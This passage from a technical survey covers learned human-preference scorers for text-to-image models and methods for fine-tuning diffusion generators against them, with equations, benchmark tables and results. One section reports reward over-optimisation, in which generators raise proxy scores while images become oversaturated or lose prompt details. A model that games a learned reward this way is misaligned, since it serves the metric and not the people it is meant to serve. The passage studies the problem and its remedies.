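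The score is the inner product of the resulting vector and the vector for the whole prompt, multiplied by a learned factor. Including the whole prompt also handles short prompts in which no word passes the mask. The same network can give an image a different score on each of the four dimensions. The training loss is the sum of PickScore's KL loss over these dimensions.

The table shows the percentage of MHP test votes that each scorer predicted correctly.

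| Scorer | Overall | Aesthetics | Alignment | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 63.7 | 68.1 | 82.7 | 61.7 |
| Aesthetic predictor | 62.9 | 82.9 | 69.4 | 60.3 |
| PickScore | 69.5 | 71.0 | 70.9 | 56.7 |
| PickScore's architecture, trained on MHP | 70.7 | 71.1 | 70.8 | 57.5 |
| The same with cross-attention | 74.1 | 71.8 | 73.0 | 58.8 |
| MPS (cross-attention and mask) | 74.2 | 83.9 | 83.9 | 85.2 |
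| A separate MPS for each dimension | 73.5 | 80.5 | 79.7 | 76.8 |

Cross-attention accounts for nearly all the improvement on overall votes, and the mask for nearly all of it on the separate dimensions. The mask adds 26 points on detail, but the network without it is a weak baseline because it has no input specifying the dimension and so gives the same score for all four. Four separately trained networks are a fairer comparison, and MPS still beats them by 3 to 8 points on the three specific dimensions. Zhang and colleagues think that learning all four together helps the network generalise.

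The cross-attention version without a mask predicted 74.1% of overall votes but only 58.8% of votes on detail, so an overall vote is evidently a poor guide to which image has the better hands and faces. MPS beat plain CLIP on alignment and the aesthetic predictor on aesthetics by only about a point each, even though neither of those models had trained on MHP. A developer who cares only about agreement with the prompt gains little from MPS on this test.

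### Each scorer on the others' voters

*HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) compares the older scorers' accuracy, in percent, on several datasets, including HPDv3, the new dataset it introduces.

| Scorer | Whose votes it learned from | ImageReward test | Pick-a-Pic test | HPD v2 test | HPDv3 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-H | None | 57.1 | 60.8 | 65.1 | 48.6 |
| HPS | Discord users | 61.2 | 66.7 | 77.6 | 63.8 |
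| PickScore | Web-app users | 61.6 | 70.5 | 79.8 | 65.6 |
| ImageReward | Paid annotators | 65.1 | 61.1 | 74.0 | 58.6 |
| HPS v2 | Paid annotators | 65.7 | 63.8 | 83.3 | 65.3 |
| MPS | Paid annotators | 67.5 | 63.1 | 83.5 | 64.3 |

Figures are not comparable across columns. HPD v2 is easier for every model because it contains so many mismatched generators. In the Pick-a-Pic column, the figures for CLIP-H, HPS, PickScore and ImageReward come from Kirstain and colleagues, who gave half points for ties and had a baseline of 56.8%. The figures for HPS v2 and MPS came later and may treat ties differently.

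Within a column, scorers that learned from the same kind of voter rank together. On ImageReward's test, the three that learned from paid annotators come first, and the two that learned from users choosing images for themselves are at least 3.5 points behind. On Pick-a-Pic's test, the two that learned from users come first. HPS beats HPS v2 there, even though it learned from only about 25,000 choices and HPS v2, from the same research group, learned from 645,090 comparisons. The ImageReward result is more reliable because that test has 6,399 pairs, while Pick-a-Pic's has 500.

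The instructions are one likely reason. Annotators for ImageReward and HPD v2 usually had to rank a clean image above one that matched the prompt better, so a scorer that has learned to penalise deformed bodies does well on both tests. Web-app users follow no such rule and may choose a slightly deformed dragon because it has the right mood.

Other differences between the datasets would probably affect the results in the same direction, and nobody has separated their effects. Pick-a-Pic's users write prompts full of style words, while HPD v2's prompts are plain sentences. Pick-a-Pic's images come from a few related generators, while HPD v2's range from very weak to fairly strong. Kirstain and colleagues also list differences in network size, backbone and amount of data as possible causes of PickScore's lead on their own test.

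MPS does show that a scorer can do well on test sets other than its own. It beats ImageReward by 2.4 points on ImageReward's own test. Its 0.2-point lead over HPS v2 on the HPD v2 test is too small to matter. Zhang and colleagues report different HPD v2 results for several older scorers from those in the table, such as 70.6% instead of 74.0% for ImageReward, so small differences between papers are not very reliable.

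All the older scorers do badly on HPDv3, which adds high-quality photographs and images from newer generators such as FLUX. PickScore, the best of them, reaches 65.6% accuracy, and CLIP-H is slightly worse than random guessing. Disagreement among voters probably isn't the cause, because Ma and colleagues had 9 to 19 people judge each pair, except for those taken from users of the generator Midjourney, and required 90% agreement.

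*HPSv3++* (2026) attributes such failures to the age of the training images. Generators have improved, and the differences people notice between two good images are not the ones that separated good images from bad ones in 2022. The paper also warns about pairs whose generators differ greatly in quality. A scorer can get most of these right by recognizing which image came from the stronger generator, but that doesn't help it choose between two images from the same generator.

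Ranking whole generators is easier than predicting single votes because errors average out over many prompts, so a scorer that gets a third of the individual choices wrong can still put generators in roughly the right order. On 11 generators, most of them newer than the scorers, Ma and colleagues found rank correlations with human judgments of 0.87 for HPS v2, 0.81 for PickScore, 0.77 for ImageReward and 0.30 for CLIP.

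The mismatch is worst for kinds of image that the voters rarely saw. Wu and colleagues had warned that HPD v2 neglects logos and graphic design. In *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) tested this by having ten professional designers compare posters, logos, flyers and similar work from four current generators. PickScore and HPS v2.1, an updated HPS v2, agreed with the majority of a five-designer panel less than 55% of the time. The designers agreed with one another less than HPD v2's annotators did, so part of the difficulty lies in the task. But Zhu and colleagues put the ceiling for a single designer at 74.1%, and a small network trained on the designers' choices reached 61.1%.

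## Training image generators against the learned scores, 2023 to 2025

A scorer's errors largely cancel out when a developer ranks whole generators. They matter more when the developer trains a generator to raise the score, because training favours any kind of image the scorer overrates. From 2023 to 2025, researchers found several ways to do this training, and their experiments show how it can fail.

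### How a diffusion model makes an image

Most of the generators in these experiments are diffusion models. To train one, a program adds random noise to real images, and a network learns to predict that noise. To make a new image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little of it at each of about 40 or 50 steps, with the prompt as an extra input each time. (Stable Diffusion works on a compressed version of the image, which a decoder turns into pixels at the end.)

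PPO, the algorithm that trained InstructGPT, doesn't carry over directly. It makes an answer more or less likely depending on its reward, so it has to calculate how likely the answer is. A language model gives a probability for each successive word, and the product of these is the probability of the whole answer. A diffusion model gives a probability for each step, but endlessly many sequences of steps can end in the same image. Write c for the prompt, x_T for the starting noise and x_0 for the finished image. The probability of the image is the total over all these sequences,

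p(x_0 | c) = ∫ p(x_0, x_1, …, x_T | c) dx_1 … dx_T,

which nobody can calculate exactly for a real generator.

### Sending the score's gradient into the generator

Xu and colleagues, who built ImageReward, developed reward feedback learning (ReFL), which trains the generator without using the likelihood. A scorer is a neural network, so a program can calculate how its score would change with each pixel, and from that how it would change with each weight of the generator. ReFL adjusts the weights in the direction that raises the score.

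Calculating this gradient through all 40 steps takes a lot of memory, so the team looked for a shortcut. At any step, a diffusion model can jump straight to a rough prediction of the finished image. Xu and colleagues scored these predictions for one landscape prompt with several starting noises. All the scores were low up to step 15. The better images began to stand out between steps 15 and 30, but the scores didn't clearly separate good results from bad ones until after about step 30.

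ReFL therefore runs the generator to a random point in the last ten steps without tracking gradients. It then takes one step with gradients, jumps to the predicted image and scores it. The loss is

L = λ E[φ(r(c, x̂_0))],

where x̂_0 is the predicted image, r its score, λ a weight of 0.001 and φ a function that turns the score into a loss. (Xu and colleagues give φ as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A minus sign must be missing, because otherwise training would lower the score.) To slow overfitting, they also kept training the generator to predict noise on ordinary captioned images.

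They tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 this way, and on 466 user prompts, people preferred the tuned model's images 58.8% of the time over the original's. The HPS team's method, which tunes the generator on images sorted by score, reached 55.2%. Lee and colleagues' reward weighting, which gives good images more weight in ordinary training, reached only 39.5%, though it was designed for simple prompts about colours and numbers.

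Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, scored the finished image instead of an early prediction. Their method, DRaFT, maximises

J = E[r(sample(c, x_T), c)],

where "sample" stands for the whole chain of denoising steps, and the gradient can run back through all of them. To save memory, they froze the generator's weights and trained small add-on matrices, a technique called LoRA. They also tried stopping the gradient after the last few steps. The table gives average HPS v2 scores on the HPD v2 test prompts, after training against HPS v2 except where it names PickScore.

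| Generator | Average HPS v2 score |
|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, untuned | 0.2695 |
| DRaFT, gradient through all 50 steps | 0.3033 |
| DRaFT, last 10 steps | 0.3431 |
| DRaFT, last 5 steps | 0.3500 |
| DRaFT, last step | 0.3467 |
| DRaFT, last step with extra noise samples | 0.3536 |
| ReFL | 0.3427 |
| DRaFT, last step, trained against PickScore | 0.2875 |

The full gradient did worst because gradients tend to explode when they pass through many steps. The best version used only the last step. It added fresh noise to the finished image twice and combined the resulting gradients, which made them less erratic. Training through the last step still changes the whole image, since every step uses the same weights. When Clark and colleagues switched the trained matrices on only for the last few steps, the images barely changed.

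Xu and colleagues had found that training through only the last step was very unstable. Clark and colleagues did not have this problem, possibly because they trained only the add-on matrices.

Training against PickScore raised the HPS v2 score by 0.018, less than a quarter of the 0.077 gain from the same training against HPS v2 itself. Most of the gain therefore depends on which scorer the developer uses. This dependence may come partly from a real difference in taste between the two groups of voters and partly from errors specific to HPS v2.

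### Reinforcement learning on the denoising steps

Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, treated each denoising step as a separate decision. Their method, denoising diffusion policy optimisation (DDPO), gives no reward until the image is finished. It needs only the probabilities of the steps that the generator actually took, and these are easy to calculate, because each step draws from a normal distribution around a mean that the network predicts. The gradient of the expected reward is

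∇J = E[r(x_0, c) Σ ∇ ln p(x_{t−1} | x_t, c)],

where the sum runs over the steps. If an image scores above average, training moves each predicted mean towards the value that the sampler happened to draw. If it scores below average, training moves the means away.

DDPO doesn't need the reward's gradient, so the reward can be any number, even the size of the image file. In Black and colleagues' experiments, DDPO reached higher rewards than repeated rounds of reward weighting on two file-size rewards and the LAION aesthetic predictor. They also had a vision-language model describe each image and used the description's closeness to the prompt as the reward, and training with DDPO on this reward made images match their prompts better. The original generator never produced "a dolphin riding a bike", but it learned to after training on prompts that also covered other animals and activities.

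This flexibility makes the method slow. Clark and colleagues report that DRaFT raised aesthetic scores more than 200 times faster than DDPO. (They used a corrected DDPO run from Black's team, whose published aesthetic results came from code with a bug.)

Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *DPOK*, combined the same kind of gradient with a KL penalty. The penalty should measure how far the distribution of finished images has moved, which again requires the missing likelihood. They proved that the sum of the divergences at the individual steps is never smaller than this quantity, and penalised the sum instead. DPOK minimises

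E[−α r(x_0, c) + β Σ KL(p_new(x_{t−1} | x_t, c) ‖ p_old(x_{t−1} | x_t, c))],

where p_old is the original generator and α and β set the balance between reward and penalty.

Fan and colleagues used their method, DPOK, to tune Stable Diffusion 1.5 separately on four prompts, such as "Four wolves in the park", with ImageReward as the reward. Eight raters compared its images with those from a model given supervised tuning on the same number of images, and consistently preferred DPOK's for both quality and agreement with the prompt. Before training, the prompt "Four roses" mostly produced pictures related to the whiskey of that name, with an average ImageReward score of −0.52. After training on that prompt, the generator drew flowers and scored 1.12. Gains were smaller when one generator was trained on many prompts. With 104 photo captions, the average score rose from 0.22 to 0.55.

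Newer generators such as FLUX.1 use flow matching. The network predicts a direction from noise towards an image, and the sampler follows it without adding randomness, so the same starting noise always gives the same image. This leaves no random choices to reinforce. *Flow-GRPO* (2025) adds noise at every step and corrects the direction so that the distribution of images stays the same.

It then applies GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), an algorithm from language-model training. For each prompt, the generator makes a group of G images, and each image gets an advantage,

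A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r),

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the group's scores. PPO usually needs a second network, the critic, to estimate what reward to expect. As *Principled RL for Flow Matching Emerges from the Chunk-level Policy Optimization* (2025) explains, the group's mean takes over that job. With ρ for a step's probability under the current weights divided by its probability when the generator took it, the objective is to maximise the average over images and steps of

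min(ρ A_i, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_i) − β KL.

The clipping limits each update. If ε is 0.2, making a good step more than 1.2 times as likely as before brings no further gain.

The results depend heavily on the reward. *Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) used Flow-GRPO to train FLUX.1-dev against each of two scorers and tested it on GenEval, a benchmark of object counts, colours and positions. Before this training, the generator scored 62.9. Training against UnifiedReward, a scorer built on a vision-language model, raised the score to 67.3, while training against HPS v2 lowered it to 59.3.

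### Training on votes without a scorer

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues devised for language models, trains the generator on the votes themselves. Ouyang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment of Diffusion Model and Flow Matching for Text-to-Image Generation*, set out the derivation for images. It starts from the same exact solution of the KL-penalised objective as for language models, with the constant written out:

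π(x | c) = π_ref(x | c) exp(r(x, c)/β) / Z(c).

Here π is the ideal trained generator, π_ref the original one and β the weight of the penalty. Z(c) is a constant that makes the probabilities of all possible images for the prompt sum to one. It is impossible to calculate, because it adds up every image the generator could make. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, c) = β ln(π(x | c) / π_ref(x | c)) + β ln Z(c).

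Any generator therefore implies a reward. An image has a high reward if training has made it much more likely than before.

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards. Write x_w for the image that won the vote and x_l for the one that lost. Both belong to the same prompt, so β ln Z(c) appears in both rewards and cancels:

r(x_w, c) − r(x_l, c) = β ln(π(x_w | c) / π_ref(x_w | c)) − β ln(π(x_l | c) / π_ref(x_l | c)).

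The usual pairwise loss, −ln logistic(r_w − r_l), now contains only the probabilities of the two images under the two generators. Any term that depends only on the prompt cancels in r_w − r_l, which is also why the loss doesn't determine a scorer's zero point for each prompt.

At the start of training, the two generators are identical, so both logarithms are zero, the predicted chance of the recorded vote is 50% and the loss is 0.69. Suppose β is 0.5 and training makes the winner twice as likely as before and the loser half as likely. The difference is then 0.5 × (ln 2 + ln 2) = 0.69, which raises the predicted chance to 67% and lowers the loss to 0.41.

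In *Generalizing Alignment Paradigm of Text-to-Image Generation with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization*, Sun, Xia and colleagues (2024) describe how Diffusion-DPO applied this to the Pick-a-Pic pairs, the same kind of votes used to train PickScore. The loss requires the probability of an image, which a diffusion model can't provide, so the method compares whole denoising sequences. Each step has a normal distribution, and the logarithm of its probability is a constant minus a squared error. The loss therefore falls when the generator gets better than the original at removing noise from the winning image, or worse at removing it from the losing one. The loss can't use ties, which have no winner, without an extension like the one Chen and colleagues tested on text.

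With DPO, the developer does not have to fit a scorer or generate new images during training. But the votes cover only images from older generators, so they provide no direct information about new kinds of mistake that the tuned generator makes. DPO can also reduce variety, because this form of the KL penalty pushes the generator towards a few kinds of image. In a later variant, Sun and colleagues replaced the KL penalty with other measures of distance. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL, gave the best balance between variety and scores for human preference and agreement with the prompt.

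### When the score rises and the images get worse

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), the most systematic study of reward over-optimisation, used language models. Measuring how real quality changes as training raises a learned score would take a huge number of human votes, so the study used a "gold" reward model in place of people. The researchers trained other reward models, the proxies, on the gold model's choices. They then optimised text against a proxy, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n selection, and scored the results with the gold model. With both methods, the gold score eventually fell while the proxy's score kept rising.

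For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the curve

R(d) = d(a − b ln d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, and a and b depend on the proxy's size and training data. The curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and returns to its starting value at d = exp(a/b), which is always 2.72 times as far. In terms of KL divergence, training that goes 7.4 times past the best point has therefore undone all the improvement. Developers can't read the best point off the formula in advance, since they would need to know a and b. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the study found no clean law for how the curve changes with the number of votes.

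Overoptimization also occurs without a separate scorer. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits language models trained with DPO and related methods when GPT-4's preferences replace the gold score.

In the gold-model experiment, the gold model's scores are correct by definition, so the curve shows only the proxy's errors. Human votes add other problems. The HPD v2 annotators were instructed to put looks ahead of agreement with the prompt, so a generator trained against even a perfect copy of their judgements would learn to do the same.

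The effect is most visible in the colours of generated images. When Wang and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev against HPS v2, the score rose throughout, but the images became severely oversaturated at around step 160. Training against UnifiedReward gradually made the images unnaturally dark. Fan and colleagues also saw oversaturated colours and unnatural shapes when they removed the KL penalty.

Another symptom is a polished style that spreads to every prompt. Black and colleagues' generator shifted from natural-looking animals to artistic drawings as its aesthetic score rose. Clark and colleagues trained a generator against a mixture of PickScore, HPS v2 and the aesthetic predictor, and it sometimes made richly detailed images for prompts that asked for a simple drawing. When they trained only for the aesthetic score, the images improved at first but eventually became nearly identical. Randomly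 switching off up to 95% of the predictor's units during training didn't help.

Lost prompt details are harder to notice, because other scorers may miss them. The table shows Wang and colleagues' results for FLUX.1-dev. In UniGenBench, their own benchmark of 600 prompts, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro checks specific details of each image. Gemini's judgments matched the majority of five human annotators 83% of the time.

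| Reward used in training | GenEval | UniGenBench | PickScore | ImageReward | Aesthetic predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.92 | 61.30 | 22.42 | 1.27 | 6.13 |
| HPS v2 score | 59.31 | 58.77 | 22.62 | 1.34 | 6.20 |
| UnifiedReward score | 67.28 | 63.62 | 22.88 | 1.38 | 6.31 |
| UnifiedReward win rate | 68.13 | 64.32 | 22.91 | 1.39 | 6.35 |
| Pairwise judge's win rate (Pref-GRPO) | 70.53 | 69.46 | 23.02 | 1.44 | 6.52 |

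Training against HPS v2 made the generator worse at following prompts. On GenEval, its counting score fell from 71.6 to 62.8, and its score for giving the right colour to the right object fell from 42.3 to 34.8. But its scores on PickScore, ImageReward and the aesthetic predictor all rose, and none of these was used in the training. A developer who checks one vote-based scorer with another can therefore miss the damage, probably because both tend to give polished images higher scores.

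Human judgements of over-trained image generators are rarer, but Xu and colleagues collected some for RAFT, a method that repeatedly generates images, keeps those with the highest ImageReward scores and trains the generator on them. People preferred the trained generator's images to the original's 49.9% of the time after one round, 30.9% after two and 21.0% after three.

Clark and colleagues tried two remedies besides the KL penalty. One was to stop training early, and the other was to shrink the LoRA matrices after training, which moves the generator partway back to the original. Shrinking worked best, but they trained against HPS v2 and used PickScore to measure what was lost, so their test could miss any fault the two scorers share.

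### Win rates instead of scores

Wang and colleagues blame much of the over-optimisation on the way GRPO normalises scores. Suppose four images for a prompt score 0.280, 0.281, 0.282 and 0.283. The standard deviation is 0.0011, so their advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 would give the same advantages, although the gaps are a hundred times as large. With a temperature of 100 and a gap of 0.001, the predicted share of votes for the better image is only 52%. Dividing by the standard deviation discards this information, so the generator learns as much from a near-tie as from a clear difference, a problem Wang and colleagues call an illusory advantage.

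Their method, Pref-GRPO, replaces the scores with win rates. A vision-language model compares every pair of images in the group, and each image's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. If the model ranked the four images above in the same order as the scores, their win rates would be 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1.

Wang and colleagues argue that these rewards are more spread out and so need less amplification. But Pref-GRPO also normalises the win rates, and the advantages for these four images are exactly the same as before, so near-equal images still produce full-sized updates.

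Win rates limit how much one image can gain from an extreme score. In a group of eight, an image that scores far above seven equal ones gets an advantage of 2.65 when advantages are computed from scores. When they are computed from win rates, the top image in a consistent ranking gets 1.53 however far ahead it is, so an image that already wins every comparison gains nothing from more saturated colours.

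An ablation in the paper separates the effect of the win rates from that of the pairwise judge. Wang and colleagues converted UnifiedReward's scores into win rates without changing the scorer, and the drift towards dark images became much weaker. But the conversion raised the UniGenBench score by only 0.7 points, from 63.6 to 64.3. Switching to the pairwise judge added another 5.1. Win rates seem to have made training more stable, while most of the improvement in following prompts came from the pairwise judge.

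Comparing every pair also increased the time needed to compute rewards, from 3 to 7 seconds per training step with eight images per prompt, and from 5 to 22 seconds with sixteen.

Wang and colleagues also tested how well the method tolerates mistakes by flipping each of the judge's verdicts with a 10% probability during training. The UniGenBench score fell from 69.5 to 67.9 and the GenEval score from 70.5 to 70.1, both still well above the results of training on UnifiedReward's scores. The researchers chose 10% as roughly the rate at which people disagree about images. Two people who each depart from the common view 10% of the time agree 82% of the time, but ImageReward's annotators agreed only 65% of the time, which corresponds to each departing from the common view about 22% of the time.

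The test also flips the judge's verdicts at random, not the human votes behind them. A random flip is as likely to help a dark image as to hurt it. On average, the flips change a win rate of w to 0.1 + 0.8w, which keeps the images in the same order. A judge that consistently favored dark images would change the order every time, and the flip test doesn't measure that kind of error.

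## Vision-language backbones and disagreement among voters, 2025 to 2026

CLIP-based scorers such as HPS v2 were easy to exploit in training and poor at judging images from newer generators. In August 2025, Ma and colleagues released HPSv3, a scorer built on a vision-language model, a language model that also reads images. They also gave it a new training loss because they thought earlier scorers ignored disagreement among voters. The new backbone made a large difference when combined with new votes. It is much less clear that the new loss captures disagreement, and other developers have tried quite different ways of representing it.

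### The votes behind HPSv3

HPDv3, the dataset released with HPSv3, has 1.17 million comparisons and 1.08 million images. The HPSv3 team made some of the images by running newer generators, such as FLUX.1-dev, on the old HPD v2 prompts. It also collected about five million photographs from the internet, kept the 57,759 best-looking, and captioned them with vision-language models. It then gave the captions to generators, so voters could compare generated images with real ones. Finally, the team downloaded 331,955 images made by users of Midjourney, a commercial generator, and counted the users' choices on Discord as votes.

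Between 9 and 19 annotators judged each of the other pairs. To qualify, they had to agree with professional artists on at least 16 of 20 test pairs. They were told to give an overall preference based on detail, artistry and looks, and not only on how well the image matched the text.

Pairs used to train HPSv3 had to meet a confidence threshold of 0.95, in addition to the 90% agreement that HPDv3 required. The confidence score can't be just the share of votes, because one example pair has a score of 0.98 although only eight of nine people agreed.

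The paper gives two figures for the number of training pairs, 1.17 million and 1.5 million. The smaller one is the size of HPDv3. The larger one is the size of the training mix, which also includes older datasets:

| Source | Pairs |
|---|---|
| New HPDv3 comparisons | 652,000 |
| HPD v2, selected by a filtering model | 250,000 |
| Pick-a-Pic | 350,000 |
| ImageReward | 120,000 |
| Midjourney users' choices | 150,000 |
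| Total | 1,522,000 |

Only the first row has 9 to 19 votes per pair. The other rows, 57% of the mix, mostly record one person's judgement of each pair.

### A larger backbone needs new votes

HPSv3's backbone is Qwen2-VL-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters. Unlike CLIP, it processes text and image together in one network. A small head turns the resulting features into a score. Ma and colleagues trained all the weights for two passes over the training mix on 48 data-centre chips, six times as many as were used for PickScore.

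The table shows the percentage of test votes that each version predicted correctly. The "plain" loss is the usual pairwise loss, and the "new" loss is the uncertainty-aware one.

| Backbone | Training votes | Loss | ImageReward | Pick-a-Pic | HPD v2 | HPDv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-H | Full mix | Not stated | 62.4 | 63.9 | 82.3 | 63.5 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | Full mix | New | 57.9 | 63.6 | 80.8 | 66.3 |
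| Qwen2-VL-7B | Full mix | Plain | 66.1 | 70.6 | 85.3 | 76.3 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B (HPSv3) | Full mix | New | 66.8 | 72.8 | 85.4 | 76.9 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | HPD v2 only | New | 62.6 | 64.4 | 82.3 | 66.6 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | ImageReward only | New | 65.5 | 64.4 | 80.5 | 63.4 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | Pick-a-Pic only | New | 61.0 | 70.6 | 80.2 | 64.9 |

Replacing CLIP-H with Qwen2-VL-7B raised accuracy on HPDv3 from 63.5% to 76.3%, even with the plain loss. The smaller Qwen2-VL beat CLIP-H by less than three points on HPDv3 and did worse on the other three tests, so a vision-language model is not always a better backbone.

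The large model was also no better than CLIP when trained on the old votes. Trained on HPD v2 alone, it scored 82.3% on the HPD v2 test, a point below the CLIP-based HPS v2. Trained on Pick-a-Pic alone, it scored 70.6% on the Pick-a-Pic test, compared with 70.5% for PickScore. On HPDv3, CLIP trained on the new votes scored 63.5%, the large model trained on the old votes scored at most 66.6%, and only the large model trained on the new votes scored above 70%.

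HPSv3 also ranked the same 11 generators more accurately than the older scorers did. Its rank correlation with human judgements was 0.94, compared with 0.87 for HPS v2, the best of those scorers. Ma and colleagues then used HPSv3 in an extended form of best-of-n selection. Their program picks the generator with the highest average score for a prompt, then repeatedly adds noise to the best image so far and generates new versions from it. On 100 prompts, people preferred the resulting images 87% of the time over those from the same procedure with ImageReward as the scorer.

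### Scores with a spread

HPSv3 returns two numbers for each image, a mean μ and a standard deviation s. During training, the score r is treated as a random draw from a normal (Gaussian) distribution with that mean and spread. The predicted chance of choosing the first image is the usual logistic function averaged over all possible pairs of draws:

P = ∫∫ logistic(r₁ − r₂) N(r₁; μ₁, s₁) N(r₂; μ₂, s₂) dr₁ dr₂.

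The loss is −ln P, where P is the predicted chance of the recorded vote. The difference between two independent normal variables is also normal, so z = r₁ − r₂ has mean m = μ₁ − μ₂ and variance v = s₁² + s₂². The double integral becomes

P = ∫ logistic(z) N(z; m, √v) dz.

This has no simple formula, but a standard approximation makes its effect clear. The logistic function has nearly the same shape as Φ, the cumulative curve of the normal distribution. At zero, logistic(z) has a slope of 1/4 and Φ(λz) has a slope of λ/√(2π), so the two slopes match if λ² = π/8. Now Φ(λz) is the chance that a standard normal variable ε falls below λz. When z is also random, that is the chance that ε − λz is negative. This difference has mean −λm and variance 1 + λ²v, so the chance is Φ(λm/√(1 + λ²v)). Replacing Φ with the logistic function again gives

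P ≈ logistic((μ₁ − μ₂) / √(1 + π(s₁² + s₂²)/8)).

With no spread, this is the Bradley–Terry model. Any spread makes the denominator larger than 1 and moves the prediction towards 50%. If the means differ by 2, the prediction without spread is 88%. If both standard deviations are 1, the denominator is √(1 + π/4), or 1.34, which reduces the effective difference to 1.50 and the prediction to 82%.

The spread lowers the loss when the scorer gets a vote wrong and raises it slightly when the scorer gets it right. In the example, the loss falls from 2.13 to 1.70 if the voter chose the lower-scoring image and rises from 0.13 to 0.20 if the voter chose the higher-scoring one. Training therefore widens the spread for images whose votes the scorer gets wrong and narrows it for the others.

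### Where the loss came from

Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025) devised this loss for language models in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* and estimated the integral by drawing random values of z. They wanted a reward model that could flag its own unreliable scores, so that a language model in training would gain less from exploiting them.

They found that the standard deviation alone was a poor warning, because a spread of 1 matters a lot when scores lie 0.5 apart and hardly at all when they lie 10 apart. They measure the overlap between two score distributions instead:

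overlap = √(2s₁s₂ / (s₁² + s₂²)) × exp(−(μ₁ − μ₂)² / (4(s₁² + s₂²))).

The overlap is 1 for identical distributions and close to 0 for well-separated ones. Two scores 2 apart overlap by 0.61 if both spreads are 1, and by 0.14 if both are 0.5. An answer's uncertainty u is its average overlap with many other answers. The reward in training is μ − λu, where λ is now the weight of the penalty.

To test whether the uncertainty u responds to disagreement, Sun and colleagues swapped the winner and loser in a growing share of the training pairs. u rose until half the pairs were swapped and then fell, as it should, because reversing every vote leaves the dataset consistent. It was also higher for legal questions and for texts in Chinese and Japanese than for ordinary chat.

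The penalty improved training. With an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model, the language model's win rate against GPT-4o's answers, judged by GPT-4o mini rather than people, peaked at 49.1% after 640 steps. With the uncertainty penalty, it peaked at 54.7% after 960. When Sun and colleagues set λ to 0, so that training used only the mean, the results were about the same as with the ordinary reward model, so the benefit came from using the uncertainty and not from the new loss by itself. Ma and colleagues adopted the loss but describe no such penalty in their experiments on training generators.

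### Whether KL training ignores disagreement

Ma and colleagues argue that training with KL divergence, as in HPS v2 and MPS, overlooks inconsistent votes. But they show in their supplement that the KL loss equals the Bradley–Terry loss when a pair has a clear winner. Their objection therefore applies to any loss computed from one verdict per pair without the vote split, not just to KL divergence.

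KL training can use the split among voters as a soft label. HPSv3 collected 9 to 19 votes per pair and could have used the vote shares as targets, but it discarded the contested pairs. Suppose nine people vote and a pair passes if at least eight agree, as in the example with a score of 0.98. A pair on which the public splits 95 to 5 passes 93% of the time, compared with 20% for a 70 to 30 split and 4% for a 50 to 50 split. A contested pair that passes looks nearly unanimous and gets the same training label as a pair on which everyone agrees.

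Most of the disagreement left in the training mix must therefore come from the single votes in the older datasets, where different people judged similar pairs differently. The new loss may help with this disagreement. Its largest gain over the plain loss was 2.2 points, on Pick-a-Pic, though that is a difference of only 11 votes in a test set of 500. The gains on the other datasets were 0.7 on ImageReward, 0.6 on HPDv3 and 0.1 on HPD v2.

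The Pick-a-Pic figure is also in doubt. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), who introduce a rival scorer in *DiT-Reward*, ran the released HPSv3 under PickScore's official test procedure and measured 65.1%, not 72.8%. That gap is more than three times the gain from the new loss. In the HPSv3 paper, Ma and colleagues also report no comparison with soft labels and no test of whether the learned spread is wider for images on which people disagree.

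Most of the evidence for soft labels comes from other tasks. In *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers on three datasets with many labels per item, covering ambiguous photographs, politeness, and whether one sentence follows from another. They trained the classifiers to predict either the full distribution of labels or the majority label. Training on the full distribution gave higher accuracy on the sentence pairs (55.3% against 51.8%) and about the same accuracy on the other two datasets.

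The predictions also came closer to the annotators' split. Singh and colleagues report an average reduction in KL divergence of 32%, but the figures in their table give 32% for the photographs, 13% for the sentence pairs and 16% for politeness, an average of 20%. The politeness data have 6.7 labels per item, fewer than the 9 to 19 votes that HPDv3's developers collected.

### Why votes alone don't fix the spread

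Even with soft labels, the Bradley–Terry model can't distinguish undecided voters from firmly divided ones. A separate spread for each image could in principle make that distinction, but votes give little information about the spread.

Fang and colleagues prove that votes alone cannot determine the means μ and standard deviations s in a language reward model that follows Thurstone, with P = Φ((μ₁ − μ₂)/√(s₁² + s₂²)). Doubling every mean and standard deviation leaves all predicted votes unchanged. HPSv3's formula has an extra 1 under the root, which fixes the overall scale, but different means and standard deviations can still predict the same vote for a pair. For example, a mean difference of 0.85 with standard deviations of zero predicts a 70% vote, and so does a difference of 2 with standard deviations of 2.4. Comparisons with further images could distinguish the two cases, but HPDv3 has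 only about two comparisons per image.

Their solution adds two yes-or-no labels for each answer, called anchors, which record whether its quality exceeds a low threshold and a high one. The probabilities of passing the two thresholds are enough to determine the mean and standard deviation of the answer's quality. Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1, and an answer passes the low one 84% of the time and the high one 50% of the time. The mean and standard deviation must then both be 1. If the answer passes the low threshold 69% of the time and the high one still 50%, the mean is still 1 but the standard deviation is 2.

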